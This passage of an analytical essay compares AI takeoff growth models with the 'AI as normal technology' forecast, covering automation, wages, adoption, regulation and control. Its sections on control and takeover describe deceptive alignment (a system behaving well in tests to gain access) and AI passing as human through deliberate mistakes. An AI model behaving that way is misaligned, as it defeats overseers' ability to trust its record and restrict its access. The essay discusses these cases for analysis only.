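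The slow forecast therefore depends on oversight remaining labour-intensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, which would remove the human checks between smaller tasks. They think the resulting safety risks will discourage firms from removing too many of these checks. Neither takeoff model has a parameter for how much AI work one person can oversee, though a researcher could try to measure this in a particular job.

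### Old abilities in new jobs

A sufficiently general AI might do the new tasks too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, planning a structure, understanding students' questions and reading their faces. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine such tasks. A prompt engineer decides what output is wanted, writes a prompt, reads and judges the answer, and decides whether to try again. People could do all of these things before generative AI existed. If AI could do every atomistic task, it could presumably do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

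This is a strong objection to relying on new job titles, but it assumes that being able to do every part of a job is enough to do the job. Narayanan's discussion of radiologists gave a reason to doubt that. It also matters what kind of AI can do everything on the list. Davidson says full automation could come from one general system or from many narrow ones, and his model fits the narrow ones better. Thousands of narrow systems built for the jobs of 2020 might be little use in a job invented in 2040.

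Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that AI has to learn each new job through use. That would delay automation of the job without preventing it, and the length of the delay matters a great deal. In a steady state,

*human share = rate at which new tasks appear × years before AI takes over each one*

New tasks protect human work only if AI is slow to learn them. In the example above, two tasks appear each year and people do each one for 30 years, so they do 60 of the 100 tasks. With new tasks appearing at the historical rate of 1.2% a year, people would do 60% of tasks if they kept each one for 50 years, but only 6% if AI learned it in five.

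### Is there a hardest task?

A modeller can keep a fixed list of atomistic tasks and still avoid full automation if the list has no hardest task. Korinek and Suh measure a task's difficulty by the computation a machine needs to perform it, and they compare lists with and without a hardest task. The human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which suggests that there is a hardest task. If so, steadily improving machines will be able to perform it by some definite date.

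For the case without a maximum, they use a Pareto distribution, in which tasks become rarer at higher levels of difficulty but never run out. The share that only people can do then shrinks by a constant percentage each year:

*human share at time t = human share at the start × e^(−λgt)*

Here *g* is the growth rate of the difficulty that machines can handle, and λ sets how quickly tasks become rare as difficulty rises. The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A modeller who believes that full automation will never come can therefore express that belief in this framework through the choice of distribution for task difficulty.

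Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Difficulty of tasks | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum; human share falls 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Maximum reached in 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Maximum reached in 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
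| Bout of automation | Many easy tasks, then an endless supply of hard ones | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years come from a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so the simulations assume these speeds rather than predict them. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the outcome as depending on both the difficulty of tasks and the speed of progress in AI. The 18% growth rate depends on settings for saving and productivity and is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. When Korinek and Suh also let automation speed up research, output can grow without limit in a finite time.

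The business-as-usual case is close to what the slow forecast requires. Growth equals the rate of automation multiplied by 1 + 1/|ρ|, so when ρ is −1, a 1% rate of automation produces 2% growth. Apart from the treatment of capital, the formula matches the earlier one for slow adoption. An economy in which firms gradually adopt AI that can do everything could therefore grow just like one in which AI gradually works through an endless supply of harder tasks, and we could not tell from output alone which we were in.

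But the supply of hard tasks would have to be enormous. If the human share falls by 1% a year, it takes 69 years to halve. Korinek and Suh cite a doubling about every six months in the computing power used to train leading AI systems, or about six orders of magnitude a decade, even without better algorithms. If the difficulty of the tasks machines can handle rose that fast, it would rise by more than 40 orders of magnitude before the human share halved. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, it would rise by about 10. GATE's widest gap is about 12 orders of magnitude, but the comparison is loose because GATE's gap concerns computation for training, while Korinek and Suh's difficulty concerns computation for performing a task. An endless list of tasks is therefore a convincing basis for the slow forecast only if progress in computing slows sharply or difficult tasks are extremely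 common.

### What happens to wages

People can still have work to do while earning a shrinking share of income. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. New capital helps workers because it makes labour scarce again. With their settings, and if there is no hardest task, long-run wage growth is twice the rate of automation as long as the share of tasks left to humans falls by no more than 9% a year. Above 9%, faster automation reduces wage growth, and above 18%, wages stop growing and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

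Wages can also fall well before AI can do everything. With the simulations' starting capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks. People would still have jobs, but they would be paid only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will find other work is compatible with this outcome, so employment figures are a poor test of their view.

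Some workers may be unable to move to the remaining tasks. In one extension, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the hardest task they can do. If task difficulty has no upper limit and fewer and fewer people can do the tasks that remain, a shrinking group earns rising wages while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. A forecaster who expects most people to end up supervising AI has to assume that most people can do that job.

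Another extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, with a 10% weight in production. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, because the fixed supply limits how much capital the economy can build up. A forecaster might add a fixed resource to slow growth, as GATE allows, and thereby undermine the claim that human work keeps its value.

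### Work that stays human by choice

A society might keep some work for people however capable AI becomes. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and call work that people could automate but prefer not to "nostalgic jobs". To represent these jobs, they add a second distribution, Ψ, for the share of tasks that society allows machines to do. The allowed share can never exceed the share that machines are able to do. It may trail that share for some years, like adoption in the earlier delay equation, or level off permanently below 100%.

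Reserving some work for people is the best available answer to the objection that general AI would learn every new job, since improving an AI does not make it a citizen whom voters can elect. It also lets a takeoff model represent permanent human work. But a slow forecast requires a large share of work to be reserved. Under the bottleneck formula with fixed capital, people would have to keep 70% of all tasks with ρ at −0.65, or 47% with ρ at −5, for AI to take over the rest within 30 years and add no more than 2% a year to growth. If people kept only 10%, output could rise 6- to 45-fold.

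Judges, priests and lawmakers do far less than half of all work. Requirements that a human take responsibility could extend much further, into medicine, engineering and finance. But a rule that a doctor must approve a diagnosis reserves only the approval for humans, and AI could still do most of the work leading up to it. For reserved work to slow the economy this much, the law or customers would have to require human effort throughout many ordinary jobs.

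Jobs reserved for humans might not stay reserved either. Korinek and Suh cite two possible reasons from earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might become hard to defend leaving cases to people. And if robots became hard to tell apart from humans, customers who wanted a human might not know whether they had one. A robot priest, for example, could make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

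The output lost by holding back automation would also grow. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it starts to intervene in year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The loss is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output that full automation could have added. Voters might accept this to protect their wages, or they might look at richer countries and demand the same. The user can calculate the consequences of either decision with Korinek and Suh's equations, but has to choose Ψ.

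## Claims about capability, institutions and control that have no variable

A modeller can set a value for Korinek and Suh's Ψ, the share of tasks that society lets machines do, but Narayanan and Kapoor make three other claims that are harder to put into the equations. They hold that AI gains much of its useful ability through use in real work, that laws and organisations change in response to AI as it spreads, and that people can keep control of AI by deciding what it may do.

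### Learning on the job

In both takeoff models, compute determines what AI can do, and people then use it for whatever it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor add a link from use back to capability. *Lab vs. Life* interprets this to mean that each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

A small addition to the adoption equation can represent this. As before, *f* is the share of tasks AI could do, *a* is the share it does, and *k* is the speed of adoption. *F(C)* is the share the existing automation function gives for effective compute *C*, and *U* is the total use of AI so far.

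*f* = the smaller of *F(C)* and *f₀ + b · U*

*da/dt = k (f − a)*

*dU/dt = a*

Here *f₀* is the share of tasks that AI can learn without real use, and *b* is how much it learns from use. If *b* is 0.1 and AI does 20% of all work for a year, it learns to do another 2%.

AI now needs both enough compute and enough experience to do a task. Once *F(C)* is larger than the experience term, more compute does not change *f*. The table assumes the extreme case that developers have unlimited compute from the first day. At the start, AI can do 20% of tasks and is used for 2% of them, except in the last row, where firms use it for the full 20% from the start. All figures in this section come from arithmetic, not from runs of a takeoff model.

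| Speed of adoption | Years until AI can do every task, *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.05 | 38 | 25 | 9 |
| *k* = 0.28 | 23 | 14 | 5 |
| Immediate | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |

With unlimited compute, AI would be able to do everything immediately if there were no experience term. Including the term can make the capability takeoff last 38 years. In that slowest case, the bottleneck formula from the discussion of GATE (with ρ at −0.65 and fixed capital) gives extra growth of about 1.5% a year in year 10, 2.2% in year 20 and 8.6% in year 38, when AI is doing half of all tasks. If AI can do everything from the start, a simple adoption lag with the same *k* gives 8.6% throughout.

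Learning through use therefore produces two decades of gradual growth, with capability rising slowly and staying ahead of adoption. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor forecast. However, AI that started on this path in 2030 would be able to do everything by 2068, which is a little too early to fit their prediction that humans will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The result depends heavily on *b*, since a tenfold increase cuts the 38 years to 9. More compute could therefore still help indirectly if it enabled AI to learn more from each hour of use. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough could make AI learn efficiently in every context. They point out that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

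On the other side, the equation adds all use together, as if an hour of AI work in a hospital taught as much about trucking as about medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lessons to transfer less easily, partly because firms may be unwilling or legally unable to share sensitive data. If the economy had ten equal sectors and no lessons transferred between them, *b* would in effect fall to a tenth of its value, and the 38 years would become about 200. Because nobody has measured *b*, a user can get almost any date from the equation by choosing a different *b*.

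Use may also make AI more reliable at tasks it can already do, rather than only adding to the tasks it can do. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% a step, that falls to 36%. The takeoff models treat AI as either able or unable to do a task, so they can't represent an agent that usually succeeds.

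### Practice without customers

Developers might replace real use with simulated environments or synthetic data (training material that AI produces). This would raise *f₀* in the equation. If AI could learn 60% of tasks in the laboratory instead of 20%, the slowest case in the table would take 17 years instead of 38.

In a newsletter post from around mid-2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers were using synthetic data to fix particular gaps, in areas such as mathematics, code and less common languages, and could not use it to replace human text in bulk. They accepted that self-play had worked very well for Go, which is completely self-contained, and thought it might work for writing code. But they expected such fields to be "the exception rather than the rule".

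Code has turned out to be a large exception. In May 2026, Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In a newsletter post that month, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that students often build toy operating systems and publish the code, and that Google had released neither the agents' code nor their logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

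Progress in coding is only weak evidence about whether practice can replace use. A computer can run a program and check the result, so an agent can practise coding without a customer. But programmers have also used AI more heavily than most other workers, so AI developers have had plenty of real use to learn from. The progress fits either a high *f₀* or a low *f₀* with a great deal of use.

A better test would come from a field in which AI had trained mainly in simulations and had few real users. Good results there would support the fast camp's reply in *Lab vs. Life* that AI which becomes extremely good at coding may develop general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Self-driving cars are some evidence against this, since their developers needed more than two decades of trials on real roads, but most of those years came before today's general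 models.

Neither GATE nor Davidson's model has a term for training data. Davidson suggests that a fuller framework could use a "FLOP-data gap", which developers would cross with more compute or with better data and training environments. He expects rising investment and automation to increase the supply of data, as they do for compute. But when he wrote, compute was already growing quickly, while the supply of high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years.

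*GATE* has no variable for data and lists this as a limitation that could make its dates for automation too early, especially for tasks that involve physical experiments. Erdil and colleagues left data out to avoid complicating the model with the cost of collecting it and its effect on what AI can do. They name data as one of their main directions for future work.

Adding data in either of these ways would still treat it as something developers can buy, as when a company pays doctors to record how they reach a diagnosis. But nobody has some kinds of knowledge until a hospital has worked with AI for some years, such as which of the AI's mistakes the staff tend to miss. To represent that knowledge, a model needs to include the link from use to capability.

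To express the simple form of the claim about learning, a model with an adoption lag needs one new equation relating quantities it already contains. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim, that AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, is harder to add. If it is true, the same AI may be able to do a job at one firm but not at another, so there is no single *f*. A modeller would have to replace *f* with a separate number for each AI system in each organisation, and explain how an organisation changes its own number.

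### Rules that respond to accidents

Some rules fit into takeoff models easily. *GATE* describes how users could cap the size of training runs or tax hardware purchases, and Erdil and colleagues say that later versions may include rules against automating certain occupations, such as judge and lawyer. A user can represent a safety review that always takes three years as a three-year lag, and a compulsory insurance premium as a cost for each AI worker. The user sets all of these before the run begins, and they stay the same whatever AI does during it.

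Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in rules that change because of what AI does. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These curbs made automated trading safer without banning it.

To see how a response of this kind could limit adoption, suppose that regulators let the number of driverless cars grow only while the cars cause no more than *N* serious accidents a year. If each car causes *h* serious accidents a year on average, then

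*largest permitted fleet = N ÷ h*

If engineers reduce *h* by 20% a year, the fleet can grow by 25% a year and takes about ten years to expand tenfold. If *h* stops falling, the fleet stops growing, however cheap the cars become. A modeller could also make *h* fall with accumulated use, which would connect this equation to the one for learning on the job.

Accident rates are measurable, so *h* could be an ordinary input. *N* is much harder to model. One city might suspend a company after a single death, while another might accept dozens because human drivers kill more people. The limit could also change overnight if a company hid evidence or the victim was a child. A user can choose a value for *N*, but nothing in a model of compute, tasks and output explains why that value would change.

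### Four companies and one set of regulators

The response can differ between companies that use similar technology, as it did among the four self-driving car companies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare in their April 2025 essay.

| Company | Approach to safety | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Reportedly cautious, with voluntary disclosure | Best safety results of the four |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment | Had lost its licence; due to shut down in 2025 |
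| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had sold its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive; critics accused it of testing on its customers | Facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |

American regulators took a light approach, with federal, state and local bodies sharing the work. They set standards and gathered evidence, and companies knew they could lose their licences. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the safer company did better because it was safer, and that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Four companies are too few to rule out differences in money, technology or luck as the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also left the outcome for Tesla open.

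A model with a single speed of adoption for driving, *k*, could not represent these events. When Cruise lost its licence, fewer driverless cars were on the road, so a modeller might lower *k*. But removing a company with a poor record may have preserved public trust in the others and allowed a higher *k* later. Whether the decision raised or lowered *k* overall depends on how passengers, voters and city governments interpreted it.

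The essay contrasts driving with social media, where regulators were slow to act even though many people blame recommendation algorithms for serious harm. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes. Transport also has more than a century of safety standards, although in the car's early decades few people thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

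So a model of institutional response would need to include how easily people can trace a harm to its cause, and to allow for overreaction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power set off a backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely limited its use. A forecaster who expects AI in hiring to resemble social media and AI in surgery to resemble nuclear power would expect the two uses to follow very different paths, even if both needed the same compute.

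### Why a response curve is hard to fit

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes users' habits, which tend to change slowly but predictably, from institutional reform, which is far less certain. A constant *k* may therefore describe people learning to use a tool reasonably well, but not changes in a legislature or a professional body.

The guide supports this with the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about its social effects were wrong even in their general direction, and he conceded this. One forecaster's record can't show that social effects are always unpredictable, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring them from a forecast of capability, as a takeoff model would have to do.

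Governments may also respond before AI has spread far. In another post from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Cyberattacks could therefore increase as what AI can do, *f*, grows, even if the share of work it does, *a*, stays low. Laws passed in response might restrict AI developers and slow the growth of effective compute, which is where the model's chain of equations starts.

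Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience instead, for example by strengthening defences against attackers. They warn that governments that neglect this may be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop dangerous models from spreading. A user could run a takeoff model with and without strict limits on developers, but couldn't tell from the results which run to believe, because that depends on whether governments prepared in time.

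Davidson and the GATE team had practical reasons for leaving most of this out. Davidson's own forecast allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of concern about catastrophe. GATE uses a single planner because Erdil and colleagues did not want to make arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, and because it keeps the calculation manageable. They acknowledge that the model therefore can't show a dominant company deciding to hold back a new system or release it early.

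A model can represent a fixed rule as a parameter. A rule triggered by accidents needs a new equation, along with accident rates and a limit. Trust and political will are basic quantities of a different kind. Surveys could measure trust at a given moment, but a forecast would also require a theory of how accidents, news coverage and elections change it.

### What AI is allowed to do

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control begins with a distinction between capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but in their account people lose control only if capable AI acquires a lot of power and then uses it against their interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to prevent that harmful use by aligning AI with human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep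 AI from acquiring the power, by limiting what any system can access.

They borrow many of their methods from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Other methods include making the system's actions reversible, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, building in fail-safes and having simpler, more reliable AI supervise it. They reject the idea that a person should approve every decision, because the person would either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a faster, less safe competitor.

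Growth models have no variable for power in this sense. Two banks might use the same AI to handle payments. At one, the AI prepares each transfer but separate software blocks any unusual payment, while at the other, the AI can move any amount from any account. Both banks process the same number of payments, so AI does the same share of tasks at each and adds about the same amount to output. The AI at the second bank has far more power to do harm, but this difference would not appear in any figure for output, compute or adoption.

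The resources that control requires are easier to include. Suppose that a second AI checks everything the first one does, which doubles the computing needed for each AI worker, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, as in Davidson's toy model, the doubling causes a delay of about nine months. Checks that use computing therefore cause little delay in a takeoff model, while checks that use people's time can hold back output for much longer, as in the earlier discussion of oversight jobs. But the user would be entering only the resources the checks use, and the model would give the same output whether or not the checks worked.

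### Earning access

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI more access only as it proves reliable. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. A modeller could write this as an equation in which access increases with the number of tasks a system has completed safely.

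The equation would work well for a system whose mistakes are unintentional. If such a system fails one test in 20, its chance of passing 100 tests in a row is about 0.6%, so a clean record is strong evidence of safety. But a system that behaves well during tests in order to gain access, and would behave differently afterwards, would also pass all 100, so its clean record is no evidence of safety. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Even according to the essay, leading models have already shown some forms of deception.

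Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can keep working on. Developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, use other AI to look for deception, and rely on defences outside the system if deception gets past these checks. Whether this is enough depends on how good those methods are compared with the deception, and a growth model has no variable for either. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. That is a judgement about engineering and how carefully companies behave, and evidence for or against it would have to come from tests and incidents.

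They also acknowledge limits to their case. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. They accept that competition could push firms to deploy AI with too little oversight, and that a sufficiently large company could do enormous damage before the market punished it. *Lab vs. Life* treats continued human supervision as partly a choice, which becomes harder to keep making as AI improves.

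Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Someone who takes this view would need two models, one in which advanced AI can turn against its users and one in which it can't, and a way to decide how much weight to give each, instead of entering the risk as a small yearly probability.

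### Takeover is missing too

Human control is in effect built into both takeoff models. When AI takes over a task in either model, it does the task and its work adds to output. GATE has a planner with aims, but no AI, company or government with aims of its own. The equations are therefore consistent with the normal-technology view on control, but only because neither model includes the possibility of losing it.

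Forecasts of a sudden AI takeover also depend on assumptions outside the models. A takeoff model can give a date by which AI could do all cognitive work. To predict a takeover, a forecaster must also assume that some AI has aims that conflict with ours, that it can hide them, that it gains access to something dangerous, and that people fail to stop it. None of these assumptions follows from effective compute or the share of tasks automated, even if the parameters are changed to make takeoff faster.

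Davidson says his framework can predict when AI could add $10 trillion a year to output, but can't predict when AI will understand its own situation, when it will become superhuman at deception, or whether unaligned AI would kill everyone. He thinks these may be correlated with things the framework does predict. He also believes that by the time AI could do all cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. This belief leaves open whether AI would want to do so or have the chance.

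A modeller could add a yearly probability of takeover that rises with either AI's capability or its access to money, weapons and infrastructure. Davidson's belief would support the first version, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would support the second. Growth data could not show which version is right, since output might rise at the same rate under either until the year humans lost control.

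## Whether a failure to fit shows a difference in structure

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, such as that people can control AI by limiting its access, don't fit into Davidson's model or GATE at all. This might suggest that the fast and slow camps have different pictures of how AI affects the world, and that better estimates of compute or spending could never resolve their disagreement.

1. The takeoff models contain the assumptions of people who expect a fast takeoff.
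2. Some normal-technology claims cannot go into those models.
3. If one camp's assumptions go into a model and the other camp's claims cannot, the camps disagree about structure.
4. The fast and slow camps therefore disagree about structure as well as numbers.

Some claims of the slow-diffusion view cannot be expressed in either model, because neither has a quantity for public trust, for an AI system's access to money or weapons, or for the variety of approaches researchers are trying. The rest of the argument for a difference in structure is weaker.

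### Whose assumptions are in the models?

The modellers doubt parts of their own models. Davidson expects firms to take about ten years to deploy AI, but in his model they deploy it at once. Potlogea and Ho call GATE's growth figure for 2027 extremely unlikely. Their list of what GATE leaves out is much like one a sceptic would write, and includes robotics, market power and the spread of technology through the economy.

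Some people who expect a fast takeoff can't fit their views into the models either. In his review for Epoch AI, Ryan Greenblatt suspected that no choice of inputs would make GATE predict a takeoff as fast as he expects. If a failure to fit showed a difference in structure, Greenblatt's view would differ in structure from the GATE team's too. Perhaps it does, but then this test would find structural differences within the fast camp as readily as between the fast and slow camps.

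*AI 2027* is another example. Most of its case for AI's importance, according to the AI Futures Project, depends on AI companies, the government and the military adopting AI. Neither takeoff model includes a government or a military.

Leaving something out of a model is also different from denying it. Davidson left out slow adoption to keep his model simple, then allowed for it in his written forecast. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, denies that adoption will be slow. Its writers argue that the most aggressive users will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis prediction tool, but their doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient today. We learn more about where the camps disagree from arguments like this than from a list of variables missing from the models.

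### Putting both forecasts in one model

Whether a disagreement counts as structural also depends on the model we start from. A larger model can contain a smaller one as a special case, in which one of the larger model's parameters has a fixed value. Modellers then call the smaller model "nested" in the larger one. The earlier equation for adoption is a simple example:

*da/dt = k (f − a)*

Here *f* is the share of tasks AI could do, *a* is the share it does, and *k* is the speed of adoption. If AI can already do every task and is doing 20% of them, reaching 95% takes about 2.77/*k* years.

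| *k* | Time from 20% to 95% of tasks | Comparable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | The published takeoff models |
| 10 | 3 months | |
| 0.28 | 10 years | Davidson's guess about deployment |
| 0.02 | 139 years | Slow diffusion after a fast takeoff in capability |

Immediate adoption is built into the structure of the published models, but in the larger model it is one value of *k*. A user can therefore go from the fastest forecast in the table to the slowest without changing an equation. The camps disagree as much as before, but now about the value of *k* rather than the structure of the model.

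This can't show that every disagreement is really about numbers, because a modeller can combine any two models in a similar way:

*Y = θ · Y*(fast) *+ (1 − θ) · Y*(slow)

A parameter θ can move output from the slow model at 0 to the fast model at 1, even if the two theories have nothing in common. A more useful test is whether the values in between describe a possible world and whether anyone could measure the parameter. *k* passes this test, since a value of 0.1 means that firms close half of the gap between capability and use in about seven years. θ fails because a value of 0.5 would describe an economy that produces half of its output according to one theory and half according to the other, and no economy works that way.

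In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that looking for a middle position between their view and *AI 2027* may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Under the same test, neither point holds for the speed of adoption. Davidson's ten years is a coherent middle position, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be only slightly wrong if *k* were 0.03 instead of 0.02.

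Their warning is more convincing when the disagreement is over whether one thing affects another at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better AI can't remove limits outside the technology, while the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. In the equation, they disagree about whether better AI raises *k*. If *k* starts at 0.02 and better AI raises it by 10% a year, going from 20% to 95% of tasks takes about 28 years, compared with 139 if *k* stays constant.

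This effect is also a number that somebody could try to measure. But here a modest departure from zero changes the forecast from more than a century to less than three decades. In a case like this, one mistaken assumption about causes could indeed make Narayanan and Kapoor wrong by a wide margin.

### Different rules with the same results

Conversely, two camps don't necessarily agree just because one model can reproduce both of their forecasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that world growth starts at 3% a year and could then follow either of two rules. Under the first, AI raises the growth rate by another 0.1 percentage points each year as firms gradually adopt it. The second is the same until year 5, when AI takes over all AI research and the part of growth above 3% starts doubling every year.

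| Year | Gradual adoption | Gradual adoption, then a research loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| 11 | 4.1% | 35.0% |

An economist could not tell from the first five years which rule was correct, because the two rules would agree perfectly. In year 6, the difference would still be small enough to mistake for an ordinary good year. By year 11, growth would be explosive under one rule and unremarkable under the other.

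The actual camps are in a similar position. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the resulting joint statement, reports that the participants were surprised to find none.

The statement describes a period before strong AGI in which both camps expect much the same things. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. If AI automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, and progress speeds up only moderately. Industries hand over tasks gradually as they learn to trust the technology and build what they need to use it. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors add that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

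The three *AI 2027* authors disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long this period will last and what will end it. The three authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 when they signed the statement. They expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to hold progress back.

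A slow run of a takeoff model can therefore match the normal-technology forecast for the wrong reasons, such as when a high training requirement keeps AI incapable for decades. A forecaster has to look at capability and use as well as output to notice this.

### What the two sides say divides them

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the disagreement as one between worldviews, which consist of mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values. A takeoff model can express some of the assumptions and predictions, but it can't settle a dispute about vocabulary or method. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on probability forecasts, for instance, and they think writing detailed scenarios for 2035 makes sense only within the other worldview. They might still consider GATE the wrong tool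 even if it included every variable they wanted.

They also say that the core of their thesis is a causal framework, in which a long chain of steps separates better AI from its effects on society, and people can influence those effects at many points. They call this "almost tautological" for anyone who shares their outlook. But a claim this weak can't produce a forecast of decades by itself. Davidson also separates what AI can do from its economic impact, and he still expects most of that impact within about ten years. The forecast of decades depends on the numerical values chosen for how long each step takes.

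The AI Futures Project is inconsistent about what kind of disagreement this is. It calls its biggest difference with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", meaning that it expects AI to improve itself until objections about its present limits no longer matter. Yet it also says the time AI needs to learn from the real world depends largely on data efficiency, which it calls "a parameter to enter into the models". It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars took decades. If AI could learn as much from each hour as a teenager does, most of that delay would disappear.

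This is a good reply to the example of driving. In the earlier equation for learning through use, it means a higher value of *b*, the amount AI learns from each unit of use. The reply is less convincing when the evidence takes time to appear. If doctors need to know whether patients are healthy five years after a treatment, even an AI that could learn everything from ten patients would have to wait five years. A high *b* can't remove that wait, so a model would need a separate delay for each kind of experiment.

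Some of the disagreement is about how widely AI is used now. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. If every doctor would eventually use it this way and none did two years before the study, 76% implies a *k* of about 0.7, more than 60 times the value calculated earlier from the 12% survey. Differences in the questions or samples may explain most of the gap, and better surveys could settle this part of the disagreement without anyone changing their worldview.

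A wider study of AI debates supports the idea that people disagree more about causes than about current facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort each premise by type. On jobs and on existential risk, opposing guests differed mainly over causal claims and forecasts. The language models classed about a third of the causal claims as implicit, meaning speakers relied on them without stating them, compared with 5% of forecasts. People may therefore argue about dates without stating the causal assumption they disagree about.

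Causal disagreements don't always require different models, though. In one comparison by Koçak and colleagues, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about, among other things, whether displaced workers will recover without government help. GATE can represent two extreme answers to a similar question, because its user chooses whether displaced workers move to other tasks or never work again. The podcast guests in the study were a mixed group, so it is only indirect evidence about people who build or criticise takeoff models.

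Differing definitions also cause some of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, cites a survey that asked AI researchers about two similar milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Given that 69-year gap, a fast forecast and a slow one may differ partly because they define the milestone differently. But the report also finds that people with the same definitions, similar training and the same data often disagree sharply.

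### What growth models can settle

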